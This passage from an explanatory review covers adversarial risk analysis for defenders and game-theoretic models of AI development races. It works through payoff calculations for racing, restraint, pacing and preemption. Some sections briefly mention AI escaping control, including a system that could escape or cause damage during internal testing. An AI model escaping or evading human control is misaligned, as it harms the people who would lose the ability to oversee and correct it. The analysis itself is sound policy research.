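5. The defender uses the resulting proportions as attack probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each defence, and picks the highest.

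In symbols, with K simulated opponents:

P(a | d) ≈ (number of opponents whose best reply to d is a) / K

EU(d) = Σₐ P(a | d) × u(d, a)

Here P(a | d) is the probability of attack a if the defender chooses d, and u(d, a) is the defender's expected utility from defence d against attack a. An event tree could contain the same conditional probabilities, but ARA also gives the defender a procedure for finding them.

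The probabilities represent the defender's uncertainty, not random behaviour by the opponent. In an earlier method, Paté-Cornell and Guikema made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the best attack, even if it were only slightly better than the next. Each simulated attacker in ARA does so, but the defender doesn't know which of them is the real one.

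### An invented example of AI misuse

Suppose an AI company knows two routes, M and N, by which a criminal group could misuse its model. In this invented example, a successful attack causes a loss of 100 by route M or 60 by route N. Attacks by either route succeed with probability 0.5. The company can cut one route's success probability to 0.1 or cut both to 0.25.

If experts fix the attack probabilities at 0.7 for M and 0.3 for N, the expected losses are:

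- protecting M: 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 7 + 9 = 16
- protecting both: 0.7 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 60 = 17.5 + 4.5 = 22

Protecting M looks best. Now suppose the group observes the safeguards, perhaps by testing the model, and chooses the route with the higher product of success probability and private value. The company does not know these values, but it believes the group values M more than five times as much as N with probability 0.1, and more than N with probability 0.7.

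If the company protects M, an attack through M is one-fifth as likely to succeed as one through N, so the group still chooses M only if the ratio exceeds 5. Out of 10,000 simulated groups, about 1,000 attack through M and 9,000 through N. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 1 + 27 = 28. If the company protects both routes, attacks through either are equally likely to succeed, and the group chooses the route it values more, which is M with probability 0.7. The expected loss is then 22, as before.

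| Defence | Group ignores the safeguards | Group observes the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Protect M | 16 | 28 |
| Protect N | 36.8 | at least 36.8 |
| Protect both | 22 | 22 |

The ranking reverses even though the company's view of what the group likes has not changed. With equal protection or none, 70 percent of simulated groups choose M, as the experts said. The experts wrongly assumed that the figure would stay at 70 percent after the company protected M.

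The company doesn't need precise beliefs to reach this conclusion. If the 0.7 stays fixed, protecting both remains better unless the company puts the chance that the ratio exceeds 5 above 0.4, four times the original figure. The choice is less clear if the group may not notice the safeguards, because protecting both is then better only if the chance that the group notices them is above one half.

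A group trying to do the most damage would cause an expected loss of 30 if the company protected M and 25 if it protected both, so a worst-case analysis also favours protecting both. But if the company had good evidence that many groups were fixated on M, and put the chance of a ratio above 5 at 0.5, protecting M would have an expected loss of 20 and be the best choice under ARA. A worst-case analysis would still favour protecting both. ARA's advantage here is that it can use evidence about motives, which is valuable if the evidence is good.

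### Guessing what the opponent expects

Attackers cannot see some defences, so they have to guess what the defender has done. To predict the attack, the defender must work out what the attacker will guess. Level-k reasoning is a way to keep this chain of guesses manageable. A level-0 player acts from habit or at random, without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

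Suppose the criminal group cannot test the safeguards before it commits. A level-0 group chooses M 70 percent of the time out of habit, so a level-1 company protects M. A level-2 group foresees this and switches to N unless it values M more than five times as much as N, so it attacks through N with probability 0.9. A level-3 company should then protect N, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 10.4. A level-4 group foresees that and usually switches back to M.

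So the best defence depends on how far ahead the group thinks, and a wrong guess can lead to a large loss. A company that protects N against a group acting from habit loses 36.8. Protecting both routes is not the best reply to any of these groups, but it limits the loss to 25. The chain of reasoning can usually be short, since Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

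Rios and Rios Insua give a longer example with illustrative numbers. The Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threat comes from sophisticated terrorists, who try to work out what the department will do, and a 20 percent chance that it comes from others, who simply assume that marshals are likely. To predict the sophisticated group's choice, the department has to estimate how the group sees the department's goals and what the group thinks the department expects it to do. The department has no information on this last question, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and takes the reasoning no further.

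In 10,000 simulations, 84 percent of the sophisticated terrorists attempted a hijacking and 39 percent of the others did, which gives 75 percent overall. The expected utility was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

The department doesn't need most of this work to make its decision. With its utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds about 31 percent, and they would be the better choice even if every terrorist belonged to the less aggressive group. A department short of time could calculate this threshold first and model beliefs about beliefs only if likely estimates of the probability fell on both sides of it.

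### Is ARA better than looking for an equilibrium?

Supporters of ARA mainly object to game theory's assumption of common knowledge. In a standard game, each player knows the others' payoffs, knows that the others know theirs, and so on. Terrorists and rival governments hide this information. John Harsanyi's Bayesian games relax the assumption by letting each player have a private "type", such as a group that values route M highly. However, all players must still share the same starting probabilities for the types, and know that they share them. Rios and Rios Insua find this unrealistic in counterterrorism, which is reasonable because enemies do not compare their estimates.

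The complaint matters less when the attacker can see the defence, because the attacker then does not need to guess what the defender will do. Banks and colleagues show that ARA and a Bayesian game give the same answer in this case. In the misuse example, a game theorist who treated each ratio of private values as a type would also get losses of 28 and 22. The reversal comes from letting the group observe the safeguards, which either method can model. The two methods can recommend different things when both sides act without seeing each other's move.

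Banks and colleagues also object that game theorists assume opponents are perfectly logical and can do unlimited calculation. The basic ARA procedure isn't much better, because every simulated opponent still maximises expected utility, but it is easier to change. An analyst could predict the choices of an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one at level 0 and one at level 1, then combine the three predictions with equal weight. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, drop the assumption of a maximising attacker and work from defenders' limited knowledge of attackers' motives and capabilities.

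A third objection is that a game can have several equilibria, as the coordination game between peace and war does, and the theory then gives no definite advice. A government using ARA would estimate the probability that its rival will keep the peace, and choose accordingly. This does give definite advice, but all the difficulty is now in making the estimate. Banks and colleagues admit that none of their criticisms is decisive.

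A drawback of ARA is the number of things the defender must put a distribution on. To predict an attacker who cannot see the defence, the defender needs distributions for the attacker's goals, estimates of success and expectations about the defender. Deriving those expectations from a model of how the attacker sees the defender takes three more distributions, and each further level adds another three. There is also less evidence at each level. A defender may learn something from intelligence reports about what a group wants, but will seldom learn what the group thinks the defender believes about it.

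Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) are more optimistic in *Insider threat modeling*. They point out that in a simultaneous game with n players, ARA requires n − 1 probability distributions, one for each opponent, while a Bayesian game requires n(n − 1), because every player needs beliefs about every other. With five AI companies, that is 4 distributions instead of 20. This comparison understates the work ARA requires, since each of the 4 may depend on several layers of guesses. Banks and colleagues themselves say that all versions of the method take significant effort.

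The usual way to end the chain is to assign a deliberately vague distribution, as in the air marshal example, and check whether varying it changes the recommendation. If it does, Rios and Rios Insua conclude that the defender still needs more information. But if that information does not exist, a government is left without an answer.

Analysts have less work if they use ARA only where someone is making a choice. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, do this for a firm in Spain with 60 staff and 90 computers. They treat fires and ordinary computer viruses as chance events. They apply ARA to a single opponent, a competitor who might flood the firm's website with traffic to win over its customers. The competitor would see the firm's security measures before deciding, and would risk prosecution if caught. The firm then chooses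 its security measures and its insurance together.

ARA can also advise only one party at a time. Joshi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the analyst does not have to solve everyone else's problem. But two governments could each use ARA, each conclude that the other will slow down its AI programme, and both be wrong. To predict whether both will race, an analyst has to work out their choices together, and the Nash equilibrium is still the standard tool for that.

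## Race games with a single choice

In the simplest models of a race, each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose, and the race then runs its course.

### Trading safety for speed

Many later studies build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

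A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

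s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. If µ is larger, skill counts for so much that cutting corners isn't worth it, and every team takes full precautions.

With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 3/5 for five. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the risk for two teams at full enmity rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

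Adding teams can make a race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill strongly affects who wins. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

In the version without information, all the teams choose the same level of safety, and there is no safer equilibrium for them to agree on. Diplomacy can help only by changing the number of teams or the enmity between them, or by getting them to accept a binding agreement.

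### RAND's two-country game

Abraham and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with two options, racing and restraint. Two countries choose simultaneously, and exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can adopt the technology too. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c in expectation from the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. For example, c = 25 could stand for a 1 percent chance of losing 2,500.

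Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and Country 2's mirror them:

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1 races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If Country 2 restrains, Country 1 does better by racing when (1 − x)A + xB − c is more than 0.5A + 0.5B. This simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain from speed, which is the extra chance of arriving first multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If Country 2 races, c appears in both of Country 1's payoffs and cancels out. Racing is then always better for Country 1 here, because (0.5 − x)(A − B) is above zero.

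The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from speed exceeds c, and a coordination game if c is larger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from speed is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Outcome | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 51 for the racer, 19 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 35 each |

At c = 10, a country gains 6 by racing against a restrained rival, so both race and end up with 50 instead of 60. At c = 25, a country that races alone loses 9, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

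Mutual restraint is not an easy equilibrium to reach, though. If its rival races, a country gets 19 by restraining and 35 by racing, so restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will restrain is above 16/25, or 64 percent. For any c above 16, this threshold is 16/c, which is 94 percent at c = 17 and 16 percent at c = 100.

Anyone using this model has to make up the payoffs, because Abraham and colleagues offer a formula but no estimates. The figures used here are only an illustration, and small changes to them can change the game. At c = 25, raising A to 150 brings the gain from speed to 26 and restores the prisoner's dilemma. Lowering x to 0.15 also restores it, and nobody has good evidence about x because no comparable race has taken place. The outcome also depends on whether the two countries agree on the numbers. If one of them believes that c is 10, it will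 race whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is to race as well. The formula is still useful for finding out whether two officials disagree about the prize, the danger or how much time haste would save.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

Mutual racing is always an equilibrium in this game because the harm from racing, c, is the same whether one country races or both do. A country whose rival is already racing can therefore join in without increasing the harm. Abraham and colleagues list this constant harm among the assumptions that others might change. It is a doubtful assumption, since two hurried programmes offer more opportunities for an accident than one.

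Let d be the harm that the second racer adds. Against a rival that races, racing still gains 16 but now costs d. There are four possible games:

| | d below 16 | d above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| c below 16 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other gives way |
| c above 16 | Coordination game: both race or both restrain | Both restrain |

When c = 10 and d = 20, each country gets 30 if both race. A country does better to hold back if its rival races, which gets it 34, and to race if its rival holds back, which gets it 66. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but they fix the harm from a second racer at zero. When c = 25 and d = 20, a country does best to hold back whatever its rival does. If the rival races,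 for example, it gets 19 by holding back and 15 by racing.

The size of d depends on how disasters happen. Suppose that only the winner's carelessness matters, as in the 2013 model, and that a racer's win causes an expected harm of h. A lone racer wins 70 percent of the time, so it causes an expected harm of 0.7h, and a second racer adds the remaining 0.3h. Both countries race if h is below about 23 and both restrain if it is above about 53, while between those values the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

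If the loser's rushed AI is just as dangerous as the winner's, d could be nearly as large as c. The middle range then almost disappears, and a large enough danger by itself stops both countries. In a discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, its author also notes that a mutual pause can become the only equilibrium if a loser's AI can cause a catastrophe.

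### How bad a loss of control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states either pause, which removes all risk, or race, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

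Suppose two states are equally capable and W = 1, so the loser of a safe race gets nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' main example, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 81.8 percent of the time.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better once C exceeds about 8.9.

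Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between the two thresholds they face a coordination game, as in the RAND game when only the winner's carelessness matters. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7. The thresholds also fall, to 0.8 and 2.2, if luck plays a larger part and a lone racer wins only 68 percent of the time.

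The states' incentives differ when one is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader can then pause whatever its rival does. The laggard, however, can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and will do so unless C is above 3.9. The less capable state may therefore be harder to bring into a moratorium.

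Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows for preferences with a C above 1, although Roussel and colleagues present these as a departure from it. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so with W = 1, a C of 9 describes the same preferences as an enmity of 0.1. In both cases, a disaster is ten times as far below winning as losing is. The coordination game comes from making the choice all-or-nothing.

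A more serious problem is the assumption that a pause removes all risk. If a pause left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a lone racer's chance of winning stayed the same, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

It also makes a difference what a pause means. In this model and in RAND's, one side still gets the technology even if both hold back, so a cautious state may still come second. In the LessWrong post, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. A lone builder gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if it is not, so with a probability p of catastrophe, building does not pay once

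p > W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of doom is enough reason for one side to stop when its rival has stopped. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a rival that has really stopped cannot win. An agreement to stop may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to slow down, provided each side can be sure that the other has stopped.

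Roussel and colleagues think the perceived C is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This evidence is weak because C is measured relative to the value of winning, and governments may also value winning more than they used to. For example, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

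### Is the race a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and even under control it would give a few people overwhelming power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would, which makes the race a kind of coordination game they call a trust dilemma.

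In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Cooperating is then the better choice if the other side's probability of cooperating is above one in nine. They infer that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The RAND game supports this reasoning, since the required probability, 16/c, falls as the danger grows.

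The 10 is the weak point, because a trust dilemma requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and that preference depends on how large the dangers are. Preferring mutual restraint to a mutual race is not enough, since both players in a prisoner's dilemma do so too. A decisive military advantage raises c, but it also raises A − B. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they have not shown that c rises more. They also assume that states want security rather than dominance, and an ambitious government might place a higher value on racing alone than this assumption implies.

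In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are ordered as in Katzke and Futerman's game, except that supporters of racing rank racing while the other side holds back above mutual restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that view, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A game with a single simultaneous choice cannot represent this influence, but real governments make speeches and build data centres before they commit themselves. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it.

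In the RAND game at c = 25, a country's best choice is restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 64 percent likely to show restraint too. If American speeches calling a race unavoidable lowered China's estimate of that likelihood from 70 to 60 percent, China's best choice would switch to racing, although no payoff had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would do no harm, because both sides would race anyway, so such speeches are most dangerous when the race is avoidable.

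### Dividing an industry among more firms

States are not really single players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues admit that policy results from many smaller contests within a country, and that an American party facing a presidential election every four years may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Companies also race against one another, whatever their governments want.

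Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The cost c cancels out of the RAND game for the same reason.

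Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms then spend enough of the resources on precautions, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can sometimes help.

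In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives each new lab its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed total. Gan sets the figures so that three racing labs spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts, and they assume that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab also brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

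The two models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the commercial prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A company that hopes to lead by example therefore needs some idea of how large its rivals think the prize is.

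Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause a race to the bottom when firms benefit from moving first, but that it may also make firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting is also possible in the RAND formula. If arriving second is worth more than arriving first, A − B is negative, so neither country gains by racing and both hold back, even if c is zero.

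## Races that unfold over time

In the models so far, each player chooses only once, but real companies and governments can change speed whenever they like. They earn money from AI products before anyone reaches AGI, they can retaliate when a rival speeds up, and they may learn to make AI safer along the way. The race can also end suddenly, because one side wins or a disaster stops everyone.

These features matter to a current policy debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or holding the most advanced AI to the speed at which safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and other leaders of AI companies soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools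 for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. An older objection is that a company that slows down will lose to one that does not. Whether that is right depends on what the other company does next, which a game where each company chooses only once cannot show.

### The threat of permanent retaliation

Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country game to many rounds. In each round, each country chooses to race or show restraint. AGI then arrives with probability 1 − p and ends the game with the same payoffs as before: A for the winner, B for the loser, and a shared harm of c if either country was racing. If AGI does not arrive, the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have and play again. Each gets C if both show restraint and D if both race, while a country that races alone gets F.

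With a known number of rounds, repetition would not help countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody could punish racing in the last round, so both would race in it. That would leave nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first. Here nobody knows which round will be the last, so a threat can work. Abraham and colleagues examine a harsh one, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Both countries restrain until one of them races, and from then on both race until AGI arrives. Rearranged, their condition for restraint to hold is

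c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is the loss from a permanent race, which is the shared harm and the change in interim returns, multiplied by the expected number of rounds before AGI. The right side is the gain from cheating, which is a better chance of winning during the one round before the other country retaliates, plus one round of extra returns.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the gain from speed was 16 and c was 10. Ignoring interim returns, restraint now holds if 10 is more than 16(1 − p), so p must be above 0.375. Two countries that could not cooperate in a single round can therefore do so if AGI has less than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving before the cheated side responds. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and react, so the threat of a response does not deter cheating that nobody can detect.

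The returns countries earn before AGI arrives can strengthen or weaken the agreement. Suppose each country earns C per round when both hold back and D when both race, while a country that races alone earns F. Abraham and colleagues point out that when AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint is stable as long as C is greater than D. But countries that race may well have better products to sell in the meantime, which would make D greater than C. Suppose C = 1, D = 2, F = 3, and the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is p = 0.9. Permanent restraint is then worth 69 to each country (60 from AGI and 9 from interim returns), and permanent racing is worth 68 (50 and 18). A country that cheats gets 70.5, so the agreement collapses even though both countries prefer it to a race. With p = 0.5 the agreement would survive, because restraint would be worth 61 and cheating 60.5. In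 this example a longer expected wait for AGI makes cooperation harder to sustain, although it is usually thought to help.

The model also leaves out the main reason for slowing down, which is to gain time for safety research. The probability p is the same whatever the countries do, so racing changes who gets AGI but not when it arrives.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's model focuses on the time a race leaves for safety to improve. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both technical research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change.

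A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's AI exceeds the safety level. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, can jump when capability passes the safety level and may rise further as the gap between them widens. If a firm stops advancing after passing the safety level, the risk continues until safety catches up.

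Until a disaster, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so both firms gain if they advance together. They concentrate on two patterns of behaviour:

- In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation.
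- In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader does whatever pays best against such a rival, which can mean racing to some distance above the safety level and then pausing. Firms that are level race up to the safety level and then advance along it at speed g. If they are above it they pause, unless they are so far above that racing on pays better.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety boundary, the hazard rate is a constant h above it, and r is the rate at which they discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, each firm's future is worth

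- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1/(r − (α − β) + h) if both race forever

With α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + h), where h is the hazard rate. This is 6.67 at h = 0.05 and 4 at h = 0.15, so racing is worth more than pacing only when h is below 0.1, where the two are equal.

This calculation compares joint payoffs, meaning what the firms get if both do the same thing. It does not show what one firm would gain by departing from the pattern alone, so the equilibrium cutoffs have to come from Fudenberg and Koh's theorems:

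| Hazard rate | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, each firm's strategy depends only on the current levels of capability and safety, and neither firm could do better by changing its strategy alone, whatever those levels are. If the hazard rate varies with the gap, the table applies to the constant rate that would give racing from the boundary the same value.

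In the example the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is also where the joint payoffs are equal. A firm at the boundary can always secure at least the value of racing by racing itself, whatever its rival does, so it will not keep to a pace that is worth less. The upper cutoff cannot be found from the joint payoffs. At a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and racing 4 in each of two cases. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.25, and the firms might either race or pace. If α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the upper cutoff is 0.125, and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

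The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader is at the safety boundary and its rival always races. The leader can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed g until the rival draws level, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Above the cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival will never do the same. A firm already level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival's AI keeps the danger just as high.

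In the middle range, the firms face the same trust problem as in the coordination game. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead.

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with α = 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so firms facing a hazard rate of 0.05 could now pace. Safety research therefore both lowers the danger and weakens the incentive to race. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances at almost full speed.

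Starting late makes pacing harder. Suppose the rates in the example are yearly and the hazard rate is 0.15 as soon as AI passes the safety level. Two tied firms whose AI is half a year of full-speed work ahead of safety would have to pause for a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, this is about the longest pause they would accept, and if their AI were any further ahead of safety, they would rather keep racing and take the risk.

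Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the firms care only about their own lost profits. If the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Because they ignore that harm, they do not always prefer pacing. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.15, both could earn more by taking turns at risky development, which would expose the public to danger that pacing avoids.

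### Capabilities hidden until deployment

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag between building an AI model internally and deploying it. The AI model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it. A firm can therefore break an agreement to pace and build a lead before its rival notices.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing remains impossible. At or above the upper cutoff, it is possible however long the lag. Between the two, cheating is advantageous if the lag exceeds a certain limit, provided the hazard rate never reaches the upper cutoff.

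With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.15, secretly racing is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1T) if firms see each other's progress with a lag of T years, while pacing is worth 5. Secretly racing is the better choice once the lag exceeds about 1.8 years. At a hazard rate of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, that threshold falls to four months. Firms that are barely willing to pace need to see each other's progress quickly, which an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could make possible.

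Assuming a model is harmless until deployment is convenient but doubtful, since a system could escape or cause damage during internal testing. A secret race would then be dangerous from the start, and a firm would have somewhat less reason to begin one.

### Rushing towards possible ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two rivals are already racing, and whoever deploys AGI first takes the whole prize. The AGI is safe with probability q, in which case it is worth V to the leader. Otherwise it causes a loss of L to each side. Deployment costs I. The expected payoffs are

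- leader: qV − (1 − q)L − I
- follower: −(1 − q)L

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever qV is greater than I, however large L is.

Suppose q = 0.8, V = 40, I = 8 and L = 200. The leader expects 32 − 40 − 8 = −16 and the follower expects −40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each wants to go first. If the loss from ruin, L, were 2,000, the payoffs would be −376 and −400, and the leader would still be ahead by 24. Tan calls the range of prizes that creates this conflict the "suicide region". When L = 200, it runs from a prize of 10, where leading starts to beat following, to a prize of 60, where deployment starts to be worth its expected cost. When L = 2,000, it runs from 10 to 510.

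A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first lowers the chance of ruin by 0.1. That reduction is worth 20 if the loss from ruin, L, is 200, and it is worth 200 if L is 2,000. The players most worried about disaster may therefore rush the most. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

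Two changes could do that. The first is to make the leader post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if the AGI lacks an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be 2L for the two sides to wait until deployment benefits them jointly, because their joint interest counts both sides' losses from ruin, but neither loss affects a player's choice between leading and following. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but thinks smaller sums would still help, especially against survivable disasters.

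The other option is to share the prize. In the first example, the follower would need about 45 percent of it to align the leader's decision with their joint interest. An equal split would remove the advantage of going first at any value of L, which is useful when nobody knows L. But Tan assumes AGI gives its owner total dominance, and an owner with that much power could refuse to share.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if waiting does not make deployment any safer. Tan's formulas compare leading now with following a rival who deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of safety. Elsewhere in the model, that chance grows with research time. If waiting meant that the rival deployed somewhat later, when q had risen to 0.85, the follower in the first example would expect −30 instead of −40, and leading would still be better, at −16. But with a loss from ruin of 2,000, the follower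 would expect −300 and the leader −376, so waiting would be better.

Tan's result therefore applies to the last moments of a race, when both rivals are ready to deploy and sure that the other will. It describes the earlier years much less well, and Tan presents it partly as a contrast to the RAND game, in which countries have not yet committed.

### The pull of the prize and the White House Accord

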